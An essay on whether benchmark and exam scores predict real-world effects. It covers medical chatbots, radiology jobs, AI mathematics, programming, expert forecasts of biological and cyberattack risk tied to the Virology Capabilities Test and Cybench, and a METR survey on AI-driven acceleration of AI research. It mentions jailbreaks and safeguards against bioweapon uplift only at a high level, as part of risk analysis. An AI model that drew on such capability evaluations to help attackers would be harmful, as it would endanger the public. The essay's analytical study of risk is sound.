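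Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They tested each model on 236 questions about the same conditions, written in the style of the licensing exam, and found that its scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

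The three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are actually ill might describe theirs differently.

A chatbot can help users with medical training a great deal, but it doesn't always. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which language models helped physicians only marginally and did better alone than the physicians did with their help.

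### Radiologists

The best-known forecast that AI would end a profession was about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals ignored the advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

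His claim about images has held up better than his advice about training. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than radiologists, whether or not the radiologists had its help. So a forecaster could have been right that a machine would read some scans better than a radiologist and still have been wrong about jobs. One study that Mousa describes found that radiologists spent just over a third of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans, and a hospital that replaced them with software would need someone else to do that work and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If faster reading makes scans cheaper, doctors may also order more of them.

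### An economist's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made the opposite mistake with his own exams. In late 2022 ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped, and saw no good reason to make an exception for AI. As he explained in *AI Bet!*, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms by January 2029.

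GPT-4 took the same exam about three months later and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan first suspected that the answers had leaked into GPT-4's training data, so he tried an exam he had never set before, for a new course. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

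Caplan changed his mind about exams but much less about the economy. He later made another bet, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring interest, Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

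Caplan had argued in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that employers value degrees mostly as a sign of intelligence and diligence, and that students learn little in class that they will use at work. Someone who believes this can consistently be astonished that a machine gets an A and doubt that an A makes it useful. The exam result showed that Caplan had badly underestimated the chance of a high score, but not whether he was right about what a high score would lead to.

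### The bet on an olympiad medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive. To test their disagreement, they forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was about 8% for a stricter version of the challenge, with a median date of 2039.

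In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would change his forecasts, which forecasters rarely do. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

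These figures also imply that if no AI had won gold, his probability should have fallen only slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.24, because he already expected that outcome. By the law of total probability, 0.25 = 0.40 × 0.08 + x × 0.92, where x is his probability if no AI won gold.

He used a similar method to work out how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would double the weight of Yudkowsky's opinions relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano's relative weight would grow by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Another participant thought doubling was far too much because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable.

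Yudkowsky didn't set out consequences in the same way. He stressed that he and Christiano had settled on the olympiad only after he named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling within four years, before AI ended the world.

One commenter, a former olympiad silver medallist, pointed out that a machine might win without being good at mathematics in general. Programs could already solve many geometry problems by turning them into equations. On a favourable paper, such as the one from 2015, a specialised system might get 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

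In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Both systems failed the last problem, which counted as the hardest under the terms of the bet. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his views somewhat less. But both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so the commenter's reason for discounting a gold didn't apply.

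### Mathematics after the medal

In February 2026 there still seemed to be a large gap between research and olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a strong student can find in an afternoon. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said then that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted him with approval and compared AI to an early-career graduate student. It added that the state of the art could change quickly.

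In May, a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, list the results that followed: ten advances in mathematics and computer science in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow in September, and more than 700 solutions to other open problems in October. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a model can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help.

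The Riemann hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved a more general version in about six weeks with the company's model Claude, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians. A month earlier, Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together in about 2050.

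In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a leading journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

People who took the gold medal as a sign that research mathematics would soon follow were therefore right. However, these discoveries were made by later models, not the ones that won gold. A forecaster who was told in 2022 to assume a gold medal in 2025, and who considered only what a model of that standard could do, would have missed most of what happened in the sixteen months after the medal.

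Brandenberger and her colleagues, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions about their careers in mathematics between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the past couple of months, 69.9% said it had gone down. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected it to become harder to get an academic post.

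The question did not ask how far the probability had fallen, so a student who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave. The survey also spread through email lists and group chats, where worried people may have been more likely to respond. The three students warn against treating the survey as rigorous data. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before the October results, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

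Respondents disagreed about how AI would affect jobs even though they had watched the same events. One thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians, to keep up with AI, or fewer. Another feared that an administrator would rather buy $2,000 worth of computing than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in research didn't enjoy doing so, and that 62% of those with a subscription paid for it at least partly themselves. People with secure jobs can see AI quite differently. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls it "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career.

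In 2022 Christiano called theorem proving "relatively low-impact" in economic terms, which may still be true. His forecast was about the arrival of powerful AI, so he had no reason to consider how a gold medal would affect mathematicians' morale.

### Programming

Programming contests, like the olympiad, use short, precisely stated problems. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, is closer to a programmer's work. It has about 2,300 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The best model initially solved about 2%. By November 2025 the best models solved more than 80% of a smaller set of tasks that people had checked.

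Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October he said that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. That claim is much narrower than his forecast seemed to be, and his company sells the product. Google had put AI's share of its code at over 30% that April, but it was counting code for which programmers had accepted AI suggestions. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work, because a person may still have to decide what to build and find mistakes in the model's code.

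The evidence on jobs is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used US payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers did not fall similarly. This pattern is consistent with AI doing the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners. But the decline began when models could solve hardly any of SWE-bench, interest rates were rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Rising scores can't explain the start of the decline, though AI may have deepened it later.

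AI has affected programming earlier than most other work. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that much of AI's economic impact so far has been in software engineering. It argues there is no reason for the impact to stay there, because the best models for programming are also good at many other tasks. However, AI tools do not always help individual programmers. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

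### What separates the cases

Some of the contrast between these professions comes from looking at different outcomes. In radiology, the effect that fell short of expectations was on employment, whereas in mathematics the surprise was the number of theorems. AI itself performed well in both fields, and the evidence about mathematicians' jobs so far consists mostly of their own expectations. Still, AI changed mathematicians' work within a year of the gold medal, while an AI with a nearly perfect score on a medical exam did not make the people in Bean's trial any better at working out what was wrong with them.

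Much of this is probably because some answers are easier to check than others. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians haven't yet understood it, but a computer has checked every line. Programmers can run tests, which are less conclusive because they catch only the faults somebody thought to look for. A person with a headache can't check an answer in either way, and the participants in the medical trial couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. It also matters whether people bother to check, since the New York lawyers could have looked up the invented cases they cited in minutes.

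A mathematical conjecture also comes with all the information the model needs. So does a medical exam question, because a doctor has already written down the relevant symptoms, whereas a patient has to decide which ones to mention. Medical students may have got more out of a chatbot than the public did because they knew what to tell it and could judge the reply.

Liability slows adoption further. A hospital is liable for a missed tumour, so it wants a doctor to sign the report even if software reads the scan better. OpenAI could release hundreds of proofs at once without permission, and a mistake in one would have done little more than embarrass the company.

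The test may also cover only a small part of the job. Reading images takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. Proving theorems matters far more to a young mathematician, since universities have hired largely on the strength of published results. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams, which would give less weight to the work AI has taken over. In an interview with Mounk, the economist Luis Garicano raised a similar objection to a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Garicano said this would mean automating complete, complex jobs.

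A handful of famous cases aren't enough to determine which of these features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. The work that is hardest to check, for example, is often also work for which somebody is liable. Progress in AI may also explain part of the apparent difference between medicine and mathematics, since Bean and colleagues tested chatbots from 2024 and the mathematical discoveries came from models released two years later.

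## What do experts forecast when told to assume a score on a biology or hacking test?

Nobody can run a randomised trial to find out whether AI makes a deadly epidemic more likely, so researchers have asked experts instead. In two studies from 2025, experts were asked to suppose that an AI system did well on a particular test and then estimate the danger.

### The virology survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

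Participants gave a baseline estimate and then considered thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. They were told to imagine the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026, leaving about two years for the capability to affect the world. One assumption was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Others were that AI did well on long written questions about biological threats, and that it enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

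SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes the VCT as 322 questions on practical virology, some with images. Many are about troubleshooting experiments, a skill virologists tend to learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. The test covers methods that could be used for good or harm, but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. On a question with five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct. Human experts averaged 21.1% on the questions without images, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

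| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' medians were similar. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means going from about one such epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. Since each would kill at least 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

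Oddly, the influenza assumption gave the lower of the two raised figures. If half of non-experts can make a live virus, AI has already given people a dangerous practical ability, whereas a test score is only a hint that it might. The answers are still logically consistent, because neither assumption implies the other. Some experts may have thought that a model as good as the top virologists would mainly help trained biologists, who are more dangerous than amateurs. The difference may also be chance, since the medians come from only 46 people.

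In the forecasts, the safeguards together removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. Developers would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models secret (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it) and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes all of these measures are in place, but developers still publish the weights of strong models, as Reflection AI did with Beam in November 2026.

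### What the medians hide

The experts' median estimate rose fivefold, but a typical expert didn't necessarily think the risk would rise fivefold. Here is an invented example with three experts.

| | Baseline | If AI matches the top team |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The medians are the same as in the survey, yet two of the three experts think the capability makes no difference. To find what a typical expert believes about AI's effect, one would calculate each expert's increase and then take the median of those increases.

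The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have changed with a different sample of experts. It can be narrow even when individual experts differ by a factor of a hundred, so it doesn't show the range of expert opinion.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* found an increase of roughly the same size. It assumes a trial in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Given that result, it estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median forecasts of six experts and five superforecasters were similar. This is some evidence that the VCT survey's result wasn't a fluke, but the field is small and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run both surveys,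 so the two results are not fully independent.

### The condition arrives early

Most experts thought the capabilities were likely to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the VCT only after 2030. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers saw these forecasts before they measured how well virologists did on the test, and then found that AI had already reached the threshold. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. The condition about long written questions had probably been met as well.

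The median date was therefore wrong by at least five years. Most of the superforecasters, like most of the biologists, predicted too late a date.

Forecasters may have been wrong partly because they misjudged how well people would score. To predict when AI would match the top team, they had to guess that team's score, which nobody had measured yet. Someone who expected a team of leading virologists to get 60% would have been predicting when AI would reach a much higher score than it actually needed. In SecureBio's tests, no model had reached 60% by September 2026. Participants may also not have known how good the models of early 2025 already were. A biologist who had last tried a chatbot a year earlier would have had a badly outdated view of what they could do.

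The experts were wrong about when AI would reach the score, but virologists can misjudge the pace of AI and still be right about biological risk. The experts' estimate of the risk given that score has not been tested.

What happens in 2028 will hardly settle the question either. A year without an epidemic of this kind has a probability of 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.012. At that rate, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one.

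The experts may also no longer stand by 1.5% now that the condition holds. Most had expected it to be met after 2030, but the question told them to suppose that it would be met by early 2026. Some may have inferred that AI in general must be advancing much faster than they thought, and included the dangers of that in their answer. Others may have assumed that only a system with a virologist's practical skill could match the top team. For them, as with Go, an early success is a reason to suspect that the test requires less than they thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters later lowered their risk estimates for 2028 slightly, after seeing how language models had affected people's work in a laboratory trial.

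### Scores on the virology test since then

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had saturated quickly, with the VCT as an exception. The VCT still isn't saturated, but AI systems now clearly outscore humans on it.

| Model | Date of report | Score on the VCT | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
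| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | xAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.5's successor also outscored all the experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's score was the highest SecureBio had observed. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a higher score, but xAI ran that test itself, and differences in set-up could account for much of the gap.

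SecureBio switches off the developer's filters for these tests, and its score for Astra excludes questions the model refused. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model knows, but a member of the public faces both the filters and the refusals, so the score can't measure how much of that knowledge a would-be attacker could get.

xAI looked at Grok 4.6's results on dual-use knowledge, of which the VCT is one measure, and concluded that they were below its safety thresholds and indicated "limited actionable uplift" for someone already trained. The median expert in the 2025 survey thought that a model as good as the top team would make an epidemic five times as likely. xAI has an obvious interest in the milder reading, though the experts had no measurement of uplift to support theirs. Both started from good results on the same test and had to supply the rest by judgement.

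### The hacking workshop

The study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues includes each expert's answers and many of their reasons. Its scenario, an attack by criminals on a large American company, is divided into six parts. Three are how many groups attempt such attacks, how often each group tries, and how much damage a successful attack causes. The other three are the probabilities of completing successive steps of the attack. The experts estimated only one of these, the chance that the criminals would successfully create and deploy malware if they had completed the earlier steps. The 25% baseline, for criminals without AI, came from professional forecasters in another study.

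Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. First solve time is a useful measure of difficulty because a model that fails the quick tasks rarely solves the slow ones. The researchers picked five tasks relevant to malware, with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one the model could solve.

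The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each task, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and writing down a first estimate, discussed the estimates for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement, and the organisers average the answers afterwards.

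Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted, but two couldn't come and two had to leave halfway. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread what was asked, leaving five for the three hardest tasks. The participants worked in two separate groups, and the researchers put people from government and from companies in each. The averages below are of the experts' individual final estimates.

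| First solve time of the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. For the hardest task, however, no expert's final answer was between 40% and 65%. The three experts in group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both said 38%. The 40–65% range describes the uncertainty around an average of the two groups' opinions.

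### Why the groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would give them the skill they lack. It also thought the hardest tasks were close to real malware development. Group B thought that real attacks are "messy" and involve handling many connected problems at once, while each exercise is a tidy puzzle with a known solution. It also thought that few people know how to use a language model well to carry out attacks.

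The two groups saw the same tasks and accepted that the model could solve them, but they disagreed about what that would show. One expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. An expert in group A gave 60% for the four-hour task and called it "very impressive to me even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on". The same natural reaction to difficulty led people to expect too much from chess-playing computers.

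It is hard to tell whether the discussions created the split. The groups had nearly the same average on the first task, but their estimates for the second had already diverged before they discussed it, when they had talked for only five minutes in total. That conversation may have been enough to influence their later estimates, or, because the groups were so small, group A may have happened to include people who were more impressed by such exercises.

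Even the experts who took the exercises seriously didn't assume that a model was much more dangerous because it solved a task the benchmark rated as harder. Their estimates barely changed between the task that took the fastest humans 42 minutes and the one that took them two hours. One expert explained that the longer task was more tedious but needed less creativity, and that solving it didn't show that a model could handle other, more useful work.

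Several features of the workshop probably affected the estimates. Everyone saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how skilled the criminals were at using language models. The question didn't specify any of this, or whether the model could solve a task every time or only once, so experts made different assumptions.

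Later models have made part of the argument testable. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag tests in 2026 because they had become saturated, and adopted others that use flaws from real software. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on one of these, although OpenAI suspects the model had memorized some of the flaws in training. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on a newer set limited to flaws made public after its training data ended, and it found two previously unknown flaws. This counts against the strongest version of group B's view, that skill at puzzles might not carry over to real programs at all. It doesn't show how often an ordinary criminal group would succeed with such a model, which is what the experts were asked to forecast.

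### The inference gap

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what they call the inference gap. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risks may come more from not knowing which measurements matter than from having too few of them.

If they are right, adding more exercises to Cybench won't bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. Even if a new version had 400 tasks and measured a model's puzzle-solving ability ten times more precisely, group A would still say about 70% and group B about 40%, because neither group doubted the model's score.

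They recommend three things instead. Evaluations should resemble the real activity more closely, as uplift trials do, though it is disputed whether such direct evidence also leads to better forecasts. Researchers should combine tests that have different weaknesses, and study why experts disagree about whether a test is a good proxy. Benchmarks could help a little by including a measure of difficulty, such as first solve time, because the share of tasks solved doesn't indicate which ones a model can do.

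One of SecureBio's aims for 2026 is to better understand how gains in model performance change real-world risks (Mueller and Donoughe, *2025 in Review*). SecureBio runs the VCT, so this amounts to an admission that the test's makers also find a high score on it hard to interpret.

### From one step to yearly damage

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues belong to SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing risks from AI. In December 2025 it extended the method from one step to whole attacks, in the paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues that set the goal of turning a score into a statement about yearly damage. They proceed in six stages:

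1. Choose scenarios that together represent a field of risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Decide which evidence about a model, such as a benchmark score, bears on which of the quantities.
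5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total damage.

In the last stage, the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for each quantity, which the researchers turn into a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for every quantity, multiplies them to estimate the year's damage, and repeats this many times. If 90% of the results are above a billion dollars, the estimated probability that damage will exceed a billion dollars is 90%.

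Breaking the problem into steps lets experts say exactly where they disagree and identify the steps at which criminals usually fail without AI, which is where a safeguard would do the most good. Cyberattacks are also frequent enough that if a model wrongly predicts a tenfold rise in damage, people can notice within a year or two and look for the mistake, which they won't be able to do for epidemics.

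But the method also multiplies the inference gap. At the malware step, group B's 38% is about 1.5 times the baseline of 25%, and group A's 72% is about 2.9 times. If each group expected AI to have the same proportional effect on all three steps of the attack, group B would forecast about 3.5 times as many successful attacks as without AI, and group A about 24 times as many. A simulation can also understate the uncertainty. An expert who trusts puzzle scores too much will probably overestimate the effect of AI at every step, but if the simulation draws a value for each step independently, high values at one step will tend to cancel low values at another, and the final range will be too narrow.

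A full risk model needs dozens of estimates, and few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of crime. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about these methods. Participants thought such specialists gave the most valid answers when translating test results into risk, but generalist forecasters or language models playing the part of experts could partly replace them. SaferAI has begun to use language models this way after comparing their estimates with those of people.

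The workshop found it promising that such simulated experts' estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts. However, correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Across the five Cybench tasks, the averages of groups A and B have a correlation of 0.96, but for the hardest task one group's average is almost twice the other's.

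## What do experts forecast when told to assume that AI matches human researchers?

If AI systems could do AI research as well as people, they could help build better systems, which might improve the next ones even faster. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which ran the programming trial, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely such a speed-up was. The participants first answered without any assumption, then answered again assuming that AI had passed one of several tests of research ability by 2027.

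METR picked the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR doesn't consider the group representative of AI specialists. It described the survey as a pilot to find out where people disagreed before running a larger one.

### Three years of progress in one

METR measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. When a new model is better than an old one, the increase in effective compute is how many times as much compute the old model's developers would have needed to match it with the algorithms of their own time, given about three months to adapt. If the new model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, the increase is fourfold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*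 (2025), Ajeya Cotra used the same idea in a 2020 report that put human-level AI at about 2050.

The participants forecast whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At a hypothetical growth rate of ten times a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of a million in six years. Growing that much in two years would require a rate of a thousand times a year, or three years of progress at the old pace every year.

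This leaves the problem of deciding when two models perform equally well. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses much of what developers add later, such as training a model to reason before it answers. METR therefore told participants to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value. No such panel exists, so people may still disagree in 2029 about whether the acceleration happened.

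| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at open-ended research projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench | little change | little change |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that developers were unlikely to add physical compute much faster than before, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR also asked participants to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert participants thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still very doubtful.

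### Why a high score on RE-Bench was no news

RE-Bench is METR's own benchmark of AI research engineering. In one of its tasks, a person or an AI agent has to make a program run faster. Skilled people who worked on the tasks for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. Participants in the pilot had to assume that AI scored 1.4, which one of them described as roughly the average of the best human scores.

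That participant also thought such a score was very likely. Many others expected AI to saturate RE-Bench by 2027, so telling them to assume it couldn't change their forecasts much.

Let Y be the acceleration and S the high score. Every future that has both Y and S in it also has Y in it, so P(Y and S) can't be larger than P(Y). Dividing by P(S) gives

P(Y|S) ≤ P(Y) / P(S)

If a superforecaster gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the score an 80% chance, her forecast of the acceleration given the score can therefore be at most 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. For an expert who gives the acceleration 20% and the score the same 80%, the limit is 25%. Christiano gave an olympiad gold only an 8% chance, so learning of one could change his forecasts much more.

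If the superforecaster does go up to 10%, all of her 8% comes from futures in which AI reaches the score, so she must think the acceleration is impossible if AI doesn't reach it. When people expect a condition to hold, asking what they would think if it failed can reveal much more than asking them to assume it holds.

The bound is probably only part of the explanation. One participant gave the score at least a 50% chance. Someone who gives the score exactly 50% and the acceleration 8% could raise the acceleration forecast to as much as 16% when told to assume the score. If they stay at 8%, they must think the score is weak evidence of acceleration. The participant who gave at least 50% expected developers to train their models for the test, perhaps without meaning to, which would raise scores without giving the models a broad skill. Another wrote that RE-Bench seemed to miss novelty and open-ended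 planning. Forecasters can leave a forecast unchanged because they already expected the score or because they think it doesn't matter, and one has to ask for P(S) to tell which.

The bound applies to each person's forecasts but not to a group's medians. Here is an invented group of three:

| | P(Y) | P(S) | P(Y given S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| Forecaster 2 | 8% | 80% | 10% |
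| Forecaster 3 | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| Median | 8% | 80% | 30% |

Each forecaster is coherent, but if one person held all three medians, her 30% would be three times the maximum the bound allows. A reader who sees only a survey's medians therefore can't use the bound to show that any forecaster made a mistake.

### Month-long projects

The assumption about month-long projects narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that finding out whether AI can compete with people on such projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration.

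This may be true only if AI succeeds. Suppose that one expert and one superforecaster hold their groups' medians, and that both give AI a 40% chance of success. By the law of total probability, the expert's forecast if AI fails is (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.205) / 0.60, or about 20%. The superforecaster's is (0.08 − 0.40 × 0.18) / 0.60, or about 1%. They would then be about 18 percentage points apart, compared with 12 in their overall forecasts.

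It is also odd that the experts' median forecast hardly changed. They may already have been nearly sure that AI would succeed. Or individual forecasts may have changed without affecting the median, which depends on only the middle two of the eight forecasts. METR warns that some of its medians are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

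### Energy and disasters

METR then asked how a threefold acceleration would affect the world. It chose events that would be easy to recognise and too large to have an ordinary cause, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each of the four events, the median expert gave a probability above 18% and the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%.

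Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts did not converge when they assumed the acceleration, or when they assumed a tenfold one. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the gap in percentage points widened. For example, if both forecasts had tripled, an expert's would have risen from 18% to 54% and a superforecaster's from 0.4% to 1.2%.

Part of the reason is that the participants imagined different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any mental work a person can. The superforecasters were split on this. The condition described how fast AI was improving but not what it could do, so each participant had to make their own assumption about its abilities.

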